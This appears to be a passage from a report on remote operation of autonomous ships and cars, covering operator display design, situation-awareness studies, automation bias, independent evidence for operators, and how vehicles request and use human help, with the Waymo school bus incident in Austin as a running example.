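The test can also show whether the display is a likely cause of an error like the one in Austin. If other operators often miss the stop arms on the same display, the company should change it. If they nearly always recognise them, the cause is probably something else. But the test can't detect a mistake that both groups share. If all the operators misunderstand the law on school buses in the same way, the display will pass because their answers agree.

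### The groups of information

Task analyses for ships and cars differ in their details, but the facts the operator needs tend to fall into the same six groups.

The operator needs to know about other traffic, people on foot, obstacles, the weather, and the signals and rules that apply where the vehicle is. For a ship, this includes the depth of water under and around it. The display should also mark the areas that no sensor covers, because an empty patch on a radar picture may be open water or a blind sector behind the ship's own funnel, and an operator ashore can't look out from the bridge to check.

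The operator needs to know the system's own condition, including its speed, heading, steering, power and damage, and the health of its sensors. After a crash, the operator also needs to know whether anything is touching the vehicle or caught under it, which was the most important fact when the Cruise robotaxi began to pull over. The direction of a camera can also be critical. At a robot-rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned his robot's camera 90 degrees to the left and forgot to turn it back. He thought he was looking straight ahead and drove the robot into the crowd.

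Intentions are what the system plans to do next. A planned track drawn on the chart lets the operator object to a turn before the ship makes it. The operator also needs to know what the system will do if nobody answers, because the choice is often between intervening and letting that happen. Confidence is most useful when it refers to one specific item. "Stop arm, 55 per cent" gives the operator something to look at, while a single score for the whole scene gives very little. The number should also match experience, so that the software is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent. (How far an operator can rely on anything that comes from the system under judgement is a question for the next section.)

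The operator should also see how close the system is to its limits. The MASS Code says operators should know when the ship leaves its operational envelope, but a warning at that moment may come too late to be much help. If the ship can operate in waves of up to 2.5 metres, an operator who sees a reading of 2.3 metres and rising has time to choose a sheltered route. Operators should also know in advance what they have the power to do, such as whether they can steer the ship or only approve or stop a manoeuvre.

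The operator needs to know two things about the communication link: how old each picture is and whether a command has reached the vehicle. A frozen image of an empty road looks the same as a live one. A clock in the corner of the picture helps, as does a mark across any image that has stopped updating.

Finally, the operator needs to know who else is involved, how to reach them and which of them is in charge. They may include passengers, any crew on board, the ferry's officer on the radio, police officers, and colleagues dealing with the same vehicle. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents with driverless vehicles and finds that many required emergency services at the scene either to obtain remote assistance or to disable the self-driving function by hand. In such a case, a police officer standing next to the car may be able to tell the operator more than its cameras show, if the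 two can talk.

### Copying the ship's bridge

A designer could skip much of this analysis by giving the operator ashore what a navigator has on board. The Russian Federation's comments on remote control stations (2021), which IMO circulated as MSC 103/5/10, describe a complete station of this kind, drawing on trials aboard three ships and a dredger. They start from the position that remote control should meet existing regulations, so the station should count as the equivalent of a navigation bridge and central control station under SOLAS, but located off the ship and more automated.

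The station gives the operator eight groups of equipment:

- an electronic chart, the autonomous navigation system and the controls for the ship's radars
- video of the surroundings
- engine monitoring, for an engine room with nobody in it
- closed-circuit television from inside the ship
- a joystick for moving the ship
- terminals for the ship's own radio equipment
- microphones and speakers, connected to the public address system and any crew on board
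- settings and diagnostics for the autonomous navigation system

The video fills five displays in a 180-degree arc and shows objects at their real angular positions and sizes. The operator can rotate the view, magnify part of it, or switch to infrared or a virtual model.

Keeping the real angles helps the operator recognize a collision course. Navigators learn that if another ship's bearing stays the same while it gets closer, the two are going to collide. In the ferry encounter, the bearing changes by less than one degree over the first four minutes, so an operator watching the arc would see the ferry grow larger while staying in almost the same place. A steady bearing is much harder to judge when a wide-angle picture is squeezed onto one monitor.

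The Russian Federation also claims that qualified navigators can use the station without significant further training, but its submission includes no test results to support this. The claim is plausible for the chart and the radar, which work much as they do on board, but less so for the job as a whole. A navigator on a bridge has usually been on watch for a while, looks after one ship and can feel it move. An operator ashore may join in the middle of an encounter or be responsible for several ships, and three ships would need fifteen displays. Remote operation also creates problems that a traditional bridge has no instruments for, and the Russian list does not mention the delay on the link or the age of the video.

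A display designed around tasks would group the information needed for the ferry encounter. It might show both ships' tracks on a chart, with the closest approach, the planned turn and the depth of water to starboard, next to a live camera view centred on the ferry and labelled with the image's age. Engine data would stay in the background unless a fault affected the turn. An operator who had just joined would not have to search eight groups of equipment for the five or six facts that matter.

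A task display shows only what its designers expected to matter. They might not have analysed any task involving smoke from a hatch or a person in the water, which an operator scanning a wide view could notice by chance. A copy of the ship's bridge therefore best suits an operator who controls one ship continuously, and a task display best suits one who supervises several ships or joins when something goes wrong. Even with a task display, the operator should be able to open the wide view at any time without waiting for the software to offer it.

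### What people notice on a screen

Researchers can also study what operators need by showing people a scene and asking what they took from it. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, did this with ten British drivers, none of them trained remote operators, in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Each driver watched eight silent videos filmed from a moving car, two each from motorways, A roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, the drivers described aloud what was happening and what they expected to happen next. The researchers sorted everything the drivers mentioned into six themes for the present scene and four for predictions.

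| Question | Theme | Share of what viewers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | The road | 30% |
| | Manoeuvres by the viewer's car and others | 23% |
| | The viewer's own position, speed and judgements | 21% |
| | Other vehicles | 21% |
| | Pedestrians and other road users | 5% |
| | Hazards to guard against | 1% |
| What will happen next? | The viewer's own next actions | 43% |
| | What other road users will do | 25% |
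| | Possible hazards | 19% |
| | Changes in the road | 13% |

The themes are a useful checklist for the surroundings, but the percentages are a poor guide to what a display should emphasise, because they depend on what the eight videos showed and how much each viewer talked. One viewer reported 90 per cent less than another. Three viewers regularly described the trees and houses, while a few never mentioned an abandoned refuse truck whose driver might have been walking on the road ahead. Pedestrians accounted for only 5 per cent of the descriptions, although a driver's most important decisions are often about them. This is a reason to derive the list from the operator's decisions and use what people notice only to check it.

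Some viewers also reported things the videos did not show. One described a second roundabout, and another thought a car had flashed its lights. A third said he had indicated before passing a vehicle, though he could not have known this from the video. Mutzenich and colleagues attribute the third report to expectation, since drivers should indicate when they pull out. A remote operator could fill in missing details in the same way, and would probably feel no less sure of them.

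### What is lost at a distance

A person on board gets much information without looking for it. A navigator feels the ship roll more heavily as the sea gets rougher, hears a change in the engine, and smells smoke before anyone reports a fire. A driver feels the slope of the road and the pull of the brakes. A camera conveys none of this, and it also narrows the field of view and flattens the scene, which makes distances harder to judge.

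Remote operators need to know how fast the vehicle is going. Some viewers at Royal Holloway misjudged the car's speed, including one who thought it was travelling much faster than 30 mph on a country road. Another decided there was enough time to get through a green light. If a remote driver made that judgement from a poor sense of speed, the car could enter the junction on red.

Instruments can replace some of the sensory information that a remote operator lacks. A display can show the speed and roll angle, and a smoke detector can detect smoke that the operator can't smell. *When Stopping Fails* describes remote-driving stations with a 360-degree camera view, a wheel and pedals, and a headset for sounds outside the vehicle. But a remote operator has to look at the screen to get a reading, whereas a navigator on board notices the deck shudder even while thinking about something else. Some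 of these signals may need an alert, which raises other problems.

Tests of remote awareness can miss these losses if they cover only what is in the picture. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, reviewed the available methods and recommended questions about things a driver would normally feel, such as the vehicle's speed and the slope of the road. They advise interrupting a remote driver with such questions only on a closed circuit. On public roads they prefer eye tracking and observer ratings, which do not interrupt the driving.

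### When an extra feed makes judgement worse

In her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested whether sending more video and sound helps make up for these losses. She first turned the themes from the earlier study into 48 questions about 16 driving videos. Each video had three questions, one each on perception, understanding and prediction.

Writing questions with only one right answer was difficult. When she asked in a pilot what was unusual about a bus stop, the intended answer was that a car had parked in it, but some people replied, correctly, that it was a wooden hut. A statistical analysis grouped the answers by subject rather than by Endsley's three levels. The subjects were the space around the car, hazards, driving actions and other road users. These four groups explained only 36 per cent of the variation, so they are a rough guide,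 but they suggest that the three levels are better used as a designer's checklist than as separate parts of a screen.

In the main experiment, 96 licensed drivers watched the 16 videos online, and Mutzenich analysed the results of 94. Each person saw four videos with the forward view alone, four with sound added, four with a rear view added and four with both. The rear view appeared as an inset in the top left corner, about 30 per cent the size of the main picture. She expected people to score highest with both sound and the rear view.

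People answered only about half of the questions correctly in any condition. They did worse with the rear view than without it, and the difference was statistically significant (F(1,93) = 10.70), though the reported effect size was small. Sound made no measurable difference. When Mutzenich counted only the correct answers given with high confidence, scores fell by more than 25 per cent overall, so much of what people got right was partly guesswork. The rear view still lowered scores on this stricter count.

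The result does not show that operators would be better off without a rear view. People had to be able to answer the questions in every condition, so none of the questions depended on anything behind the car, and the inset could distract but could hardly help. The inset also always covered a corner of the forward view. Mutzenich had checked that this corner held nothing relevant to the questions, but she suggests that a future study should cover the same corner with a black box when the rear view is absent. The participants also weren't driving, and a remote driver about to change lanes would have a reason to look behind. In the earlier study, which had only ten people, the rear view had no clear effect, and one viewer had used it to see how many cars were waiting behind.

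The finding about sound has similar limits. No question depended on a sound, the microphone on the bonnet picked up wind noise, and people listened through their own speakers at home. In the one video with a car horn, scores were somewhat higher with the sound on. An operator who has to notice an ambulance before it comes into view might benefit greatly from a microphone.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that even an accurate feed takes attention away from the scene ahead, because the operator has to look at it, work out how it relates to the other pictures and decide whether it matters. A designer who adds a feed should be able to name the decision it helps the operator make. A rear view is useful during a lane change or when a car has to reverse out of a blocked street, so the display could enlarge it then and shrink it afterwards.

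The way the operator looks around the scene also affects their decisions. In another of Mutzenich's experiments, people watched 360-degree videos filmed from a stationary car in situations where an automated vehicle would probably need help. They had to decide whether the car should go left, right, forward or back. Some wore a headset and looked around by moving their heads, and others used a screen and turned the view with a mouse. On average, people with headsets took 80 per cent as long to decide as those using a screen, and were more than twice as likely to choose correctly. Mutzenich recommends headsets for short periods only, because of the workload they can impose.

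This experiment comes closer to the sufficiency test than the others because it measured people's choices rather than their memory. Both formats offered the same 360-degree scenes, but the choices differed considerably in speed and accuracy. A company that wants to show that its operators have enough information therefore has to test them on the display they will use, since a list of the feeds would be the same for both formats.

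## Keeping the operator's judgement independent of the system

An operator who sees only the system's list of detected objects cannot notice an object that the system has missed. For example, the software on the coastal cargo ship might detect the ferry and two buoys but miss a fibreglass rowing boat ahead. The operator's chart then shows only the ferry and the buoys, so the operator compares the planned route with the chart, finds it clear and approves it. This approval is not an independent check, because everything the operator knows about the water ahead came from the software.

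The operator can use the software's conclusions and still analyse the situation independently, as long as some other evidence arrives by a route that the software's mistakes cannot affect. Engineers call a fault that defeats two safeguards at once a common-cause failure. The more faults there are that can affect both the software and the operator, the less protection the operator adds.

In remote assistance, the operator may not be watching, and software that has not detected the boat will not request help with it. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) found a similar weakness in automated ships with officers on board but nobody permanently on the bridge. The officers depend on the system to alert them, so if its designers set an alarm limit wrongly, the alarm may come too late or never.

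### One missed boat, from sensor to screen

The boat can drop out of the image at several points before the image reaches the operator. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes remote viewing as a process of breaking a scene down, transmitting it and rebuilding it, in which each step can distort the operator's picture.

| Stage | Example of a fault | Software | Operator with the object list only | Operator who also has camera and radar pictures |
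|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Salt covers the camera lens, and the boat is in the radar's blind sector | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| Detection | The software discards a weak echo as a wave | Blind | Blind | Can see the boat |
| Classification | The software labels the boat as a buoy | Wrong | Wrong | Can see that the label is wrong |
| Transmission | Video compression blurs the boat into the water | Unaffected | Unaffected | Has to rely on the list |
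| Display | The boat's symbol appears in the wrong place | Unaffected | Wrong | Can see the mismatch |

The sensing fault blinds the software and both operators, and a better screen cannot fix it. The transmission fault is a reason to keep the object list. According to *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), operators struggle to identify traffic cones and bicycles from compressed video alone, while software on the vehicle can work from the original images.

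"Raw" data has usually been through some processing too. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) gave remote drivers a view from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. To avoid overloading the drivers, they filtered out the ground using a height threshold of 0.2 metres. This could have removed a brick on the road from what the paper calls a raw point cloud. If the same filter feeds the detection software and the operator's screen, it is another place where a single fault can hide an object from both.

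### What a second look is worth

Suppose the software misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and an operator with raw video catches 90 per cent of those misses. (These figures and the variations below are illustrative.) The rate of obstacles that both miss is:

(1 / 1,000) × (1 − 0.9) = 1 / 10,000

An operator who sees only the object list catches none of the system's errors, so the error rate stays at 1 in 1,000. With raw video, the operator and system together are ten times safer.

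The 90 per cent has to be the operator's success rate on the obstacles that the software missed, which are probably harder than average. Darkness and spray that hide an obstacle from the software can also hide it from a person. If 30 per cent of the software's misses come from a sensor fault that also blinds the operator, the 90 per cent applies only to the remaining 70 per cent. The operator therefore misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 per cent, of the obstacles that the software missed.

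People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications on visual search, reports that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10 per cent to 30 or 40. Searchers can still tell a target from its background about as well as before, but they require more evidence before they report one. In these experiments, rare targets appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of trials, whereas the cargo ship's operator would meet an undetected obstacle in 0.1 per cent of encounters.

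| Operator's evidence | Obstacles missed by both in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Object list only | 10 |
| Raw video; operator catches 90% | 1 |
| The same, but 30% of the misses come from a shared fault | 3.7 |
| The same shared fault, and the operator catches only 70% of the rest | 5.1 |

The last row may still be too optimistic. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, participants searching moving displays found only 37.3 per cent of rare targets, although the task was hard even when targets were common.

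An operator who wrongly objects in 1 per cent of encounters will raise about 100 false objections in 10,000 encounters, compared with at most nine correct ones. An operator who learns that objections are usually wrong will make fewer of them, including fewer correct ones. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a short block of searches with many targets, with feedback on each answer, made people readier to report targets in the long blocks that followed. As a possible remedy, a remote operations centre could start a shift with recordings full of objects that its software had missed.

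### Giving the operator other evidence

The most common remedy is to show video beside the processed objects, as Waymo does. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the same arrangement at Cruise, Motional and Zoox. Video is particularly important when the operator can correct the software's perception. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a design in which the operator sees the detected objects in a 3D scene with video laid over it, draws a polygon around a doubtful object, and marks the area as an obstacle or free space. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) argues that to make such a correction on good grounds, an operator needs the raw sensor data, the software's model of the scene and the software's plan. The polygon design deals with false and uncertain detections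 that have stopped the car, so it doesn't help when the software has missed an object entirely.

Boxes around detected objects make video quicker to read, but they also draw the operator's attention to what the software has already found. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 20 participants, found that the effect of highlighting depended on the traffic and on the type and location of the object. An operator should at least be able to switch the boxes off.

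A separate sensor helps with the sensing fault if it fails under different conditions from the original. A thermal camera might pick out the person in the rowing boat at night, and a harbour authority's radar would not share the ship's blind sector. Somebody has to pay for the extra equipment, keep it aligned and decide what happens when two sensors disagree. The operator loses the independent check if the software merges all the sources and sends only the merged result.

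Kuczma and colleagues tested whether a second sensor overloads the operator. Eighteen people, mostly students, remotely drove a car-sized vehicle around an obstacle course with cameras alone, with lidar alone, and with a display that combined front video and lidar. They rated the combined display the most usable. Its average workload score was 35 out of 100, against 43 for cameras and 48 for lidar, though only the difference from lidar was statistically significant. Average collisions per lap were 1.5 with cameras, 1.6 with both and 1.9 with lidar, with no significant differences. The collision results therefore don't support the paper's claim that the combined display "maximizes safety margins". The trial suggests that a second sensor doesn't have to make the work harder, but it didn't test whether people notice objects that detection software has missed.

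### Showing uncertainty and intentions

The software gives confidence figures only for objects it has detected, so the undetected rowing boat has none. It could instead show echoes below its detection threshold, perhaps as faint marks on the chart. The operator could then check the boat's echo on camera, but the chart would also show many echoes from waves.

Hiding a system's uncertain results makes the screen cleaner but can lead the operator to miss things. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who judged three cases without AI and then six more with it. Withholding the AI's unsure predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more conditions. For an operator looking for obstacles, missing one is usually worse than a false alarm.

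Displaying the system's planned track uses almost no bandwidth, because the track is just a short list of positions. If the track runs straight through a boat that the operator can see on camera, the software has probably missed the boat. Without the camera picture, the operator would see the track crossing apparently empty water and have no warning of the error.

Some designers would add the reasons for a plan. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that compares a ship's proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, such as a turn to port. The planner gives each possible track τ in situation S a total cost:

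φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Each f is a track's penalty on one objective, such as avoiding collisions, following the collision regulations or staying close to the planned speed. The planner picks the track with the lowest total penalty. The display then finds the objective on which that track beats the alternative by the most, and might show that the alternative would pass too close to another ship.

Four experienced deck officers tried the display in simulated encounters. The explanations helped them understand the planner's objectives, especially with several ships nearby, but could also increase their workload. The simulation gave the planner the exact positions of the other ships, so the study could not show whether explanations reveal an object the planner has missed. The formula suggests that they would not, because a boat missing from S adds nothing to the collision cost of any track. The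 explanation would be wrong but still consistent and persuasive.

### Automation bias

Operators with good evidence may still follow the system when it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict measure of this automation bias, which counts the cases in which a person changes an initially correct answer to match a wrong output.

Wrong suggestions from a system can greatly reduce the accuracy of a person's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and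 19.8 per cent.

Other experiments find much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray images lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Remote operators are trained and care about the outcome, so the worst laboratory figures probably overstate the effect on them, although the radiologists were also trained.

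A change in judgement can also stay hidden behind a steady accuracy score. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some received only tools for exploring the evidence. Benk and Miller calculated how much evidence people required before answering "yes":

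c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepted, F is the share of false themes they accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means the person needs less evidence to accept a theme.

Plain recommendations lowered the threshold c by 0.19 compared with working alone, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change c significantly, but each decision took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their threshold moved just as much.

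A company that measures only how many answers its remote operators get right could therefore miss a shift towards the more dangerous mistake.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance is mixed, and their effect depends mostly on how easy they are to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant.

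A useful explanation for a remote operator would therefore point to something visible in the video. If the software classifies a school bus as a lorry, the operator can check "No stop arm", shown with a box around the side of the bus, in a second. Reading a paragraph about why the software chose "lorry" takes longer than recognising the bus. Neither kind of explanation can point to an object that the software has missed.

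Correcting the system should also be easy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approving a route takes one click but rejecting it takes a menu and a written reason, operators are likely to approve some routes they should reject.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

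A system can also require the operator to enter a judgement before it shows its own. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) with 150 people who judged defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in one of three cases. In that case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw it first.

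The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2 per cent of their final answers were correct, not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent in the other group at the same step. Few people in either group fully accepted the wrong assessment. Most of those who answered incorrectly chose a "medium" probability of guilt, a middle option that a remote operator does not have when deciding whether a car should go or stay.

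However, people who judged first did worse when the AI was right. Of these people, 35.1 per cent were right in both cases, compared with 63.2 per cent of those who had already seen its assessment. The method also does not reliably prevent bias, since *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three similar measures failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

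Together, the results suggest that the system should record the operator's first answer and treat a disagreement with its proposal as a reason to wait, perhaps for a second operator. Much of the benefit is lost if the operator can revise the answer after seeing the proposal. The method suits a stopped car better than a ship that must turn within seconds.

### How much independence is enough

A company can reply that full independence is impossible over a limited link. The cameras in the trial by Kuczma and colleagues were modest, at 960 by 600 pixels and 15 frames a second. At 24 bits per pixel, three of them produce about 622 megabits per second before compression. If a mobile connection carries 20 megabits per second (an illustrative figure), the vehicle has to reduce the data by about 97 per cent, by compressing or discarding it. Even a perfect link would deliver only what the vehicle's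 sensors recorded.

The reply is correct, but how the vehicle chooses which image data to discard matters. If the software reserves the sharpest detail for objects it has detected, the rowing boat, which it has not detected, will look blurred to the operator. The operator should be able to choose an area and request a sharp picture of it. One uncompressed frame from such a camera takes about 0.7 seconds to send at 20 megabits per second, which is an acceptable delay for a stopped car.

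The law does not seem to require perfection either. Neves da Luz reads the MASS Code's call for explainable software as met if people can assess whether an output is reliable in the conditions the system was designed for, even without a reconstruction of every computational step.

How much independence suffices depends on the harm from a wrong answer and on whether anything else would catch it. The following allocation is a reasonable starting point, though no rule prescribes it:

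| Decision | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|
| Slow down to save fuel | The system's own data |
| Stop a vehicle that can stop safely | Any credible sign of danger, from any source |
| Answer a question about a visible object | Sharp video of the object, with replay, before the system's own answer |
| Release a stopped car | Video of the whole path and the area around the car, with the detected objects beside it |
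| Approve a ship's route through traffic | Camera and radar pictures that have not passed through the detection software, plus a sensor that fails under different conditions |
| Move a car after a collision | All of the car's views, and a person at the scene if any area near or under the car is out of sight |

Operators need the least independent evidence to stop a vehicle, because a mistaken stop usually does little harm, although it may do more when a ship is in a narrow channel. They need the most before moving a car after a collision. The software may already have misclassified the crash, as it did in the Cruise case, and more video from the same cameras cannot show an area that none of them covers.

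## Answering the system's requests for help

Most of a remote assistant's work begins with a request from the system, so the quality of the help depends partly on how the software presents the request. It also depends on who receives the request, how long it goes unanswered and what the vehicle does with the reply.

### What triggers a request

The letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Markey in early 2026 describe several situations that lead to requests for help. May Mobility's software requests help when its best option lies outside the driving behaviour that the company approved in advance. Tesla's operators also answer calls from passengers. After a suspected collision, a Waymo car prompts an operator to confirm that one occurred, although the company designed the car to pull over whatever the reply. According to Waymo's letter, its cars sometimes request help even when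 they could proceed confidently, because the company treats the second opinion as an extra safeguard.

The mix of requests changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6 per cent. The remaining requests are probably more varied, and an operator who has practised on earlier requests may be poorly prepared for them.

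### What a request should carry

A complete request includes a question, the evidence for answering it, the available options, a deadline, and what the system will do if nobody answers. The table shows how a designer might fill these in for the school bus in Austin and for the coastal cargo ship. In the ship example, the software needs permission because turning to avoid the ferry would take the ship outside the company's approved route corridor.

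| Part of the request | Car facing a school bus | Ship meeting a ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a stop arm out on this bus? | May the ship leave its corridor to pass behind the ferry? |
| Evidence | Sharp live view of the bus, with replay | Radar and camera pictures, both ships' tracks, depth to starboard |
| Options | Yes; no; can't tell | Approve; choose another manoeuvre; take over |
| Deadline | None while the car is safely stopped | Three minutes |
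| If nobody answers | Stay stopped | Make the turn and raise an alarm |

The list of answers should include "can't tell" because an operator who can choose only "yes" or "no" has to guess when the picture is poor. The question about the stop arm also asks about only one thing, unlike the double question that Waymo's software sent.

The ship's deadline comes from working backwards. If the ship turns 60 degrees to starboard after a delay of T minutes, the closest-approach formula gives a passing distance of about:

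d = 1.07 − 0.136T nautical miles

Each minute of waiting therefore reduces the passing distance by about 0.14 nautical miles. If the company wants the ships to pass at least half a mile apart, the turn must begin within 4.2 minutes. Allowing about a minute for the software to act and the ship to respond to its rudder leaves the operator three minutes to answer.

### From the queue to the vehicle

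Waymo's software matches each request with an available operator certified for that type of task. The tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, to harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. If an operator logs out for a break or a whole centre loses power, the software gives the work to someone else. A separate team based in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. Tesla's software also assigns operators to cars from a queue of requests.

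Waymo's letter gives the average time from a request to the operator's advice as "a matter of seconds", including the transmission delay and the time to review the scene. An average can be short even when some waits are very long. If 99 requests take five seconds each and one takes ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds. A regulator would learn more from the time within which 99 per cent of requests are answered, measured separately for the busiest hours.

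The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an operator to answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an operator answers. When this happens, the software needs to withdraw the request so that nobody spends time on it. It also needs to reject any answer that arrives after the scene has changed. May Mobility lists a block on expired commands among its cybersecurity controls, which could also stop late answers.

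When an answer arrives in time, the software checks it. Waymo's cars can refuse an unsafe path that an operator suggests, but in Austin the car accepted the wrong "No" and passed the bus. The software checks a path mainly for things the car might hit, and the lane beside a school bus can be empty. The operator's answer was also wrong about the fact the software needed to determine that it had to wait.

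The software could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose it starts with a 90 per cent probability that the bus has active signals, and operators answer this kind of question wrongly 2 per cent of the time. (Both figures are illustrative.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

A 16 per cent chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus is too high, so the car should stay stopped and ask a second operator. A second "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.4 per cent if the two operators' mistakes were independent. Two people looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher.

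*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the questions of whether the operator in the Austin incident held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Neither the lack of a licence nor a delay seems the most likely explanation. The operator worked in Michigan, and the car and the bus were stationary, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene.

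The request should stay open until the vehicle has finished the manoeuvre. At Waymo, the operator returns to the general pool when the car proceeds. Keeping operators connected for another 20 seconds would reduce the number of requests each could handle, but it would give them a chance to notice their mistakes.

The NTSB is investigating several cases, including the one in Austin. In October 2025, the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses. On 10 December, a month before the operator's wrong answer, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents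 happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. Waymo replied that its cars had improved and had received no citations since March. A software update can't correct an operator's wrong answer unless it changes when the car requests help or how it uses the reply.

### Alerts on ships

A ship sends its operator alerts as well as requests. An alert draws attention to a condition, such as a failed generator, and may not need a reply. Chapter 13 of the MASS Code builds on IMO's standard for alerts on a ship's bridge, which sorts them by urgency into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions. An alarm needs immediate attention and action, a warning needs attention as a precaution, and a caution reports something out of the ordinary.

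Under the IMO Code, one situation should produce no more than one alert, if practicable. If a generator failure cuts power to the radar, a steering pump and two cameras, five separate alarms would leave the operator to work out that they have the same cause. A single alert should identify the generator and explain the consequences well enough for the operator to decide what to do, for example "Generator 2 failed, no backup for steering" rather than just "Generator 2 failed".

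Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts. Other stations may display the alerts, and should show what the operator in charge has done about them. Without this rule, one operator could silence an alarm that a colleague needed, or each could assume that the other was dealing with it. The master should receive alerts at all times.

Stations that display alerts from several ships should be able to group them by ship, and operators should be able to delegate the alerts for selected ships to another station. An operator handling the ferry encounter could pass the alerts for two other ships to a colleague and keep only those that matter for the turn. The Code classifies abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship as alarms, so a satellite fault that would be minor on one ship becomes an alarm when it affects three. If an emergency alarm goes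 off, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

The principles in chapter 13 neither require an alert to state a deadline nor limit how many alerts one operator may receive in an hour. The company and its flag state have to decide both.

### Removing an alert for stationary vehicles

An alert can also reassure an operator that no action is needed. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, for 15 minutes each. The participants had to identify stuck vehicles and pass them to another operator. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message giving the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights".

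The border normally turned amber after a vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. In each trial, one vehicle stopped for much longer than that in its last event, but the border did not change. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, and both differences were statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell had expected participants to miss more of the vehicles that needed help.

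Bogg and Birrell attribute this to people's discomfort with unresolved situations and their preference for acting over waiting. In their view, the amber border showed participants that the vehicle had registered the stop. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not see whether anything was progressing.

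Another, simpler explanation is that participants suspected a fault. They had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was moving, so they had good reason to be suspicious if the border stayed green while the timer ran and the picture stood still. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about removing an alert that people expect than about whether an interface should have one.

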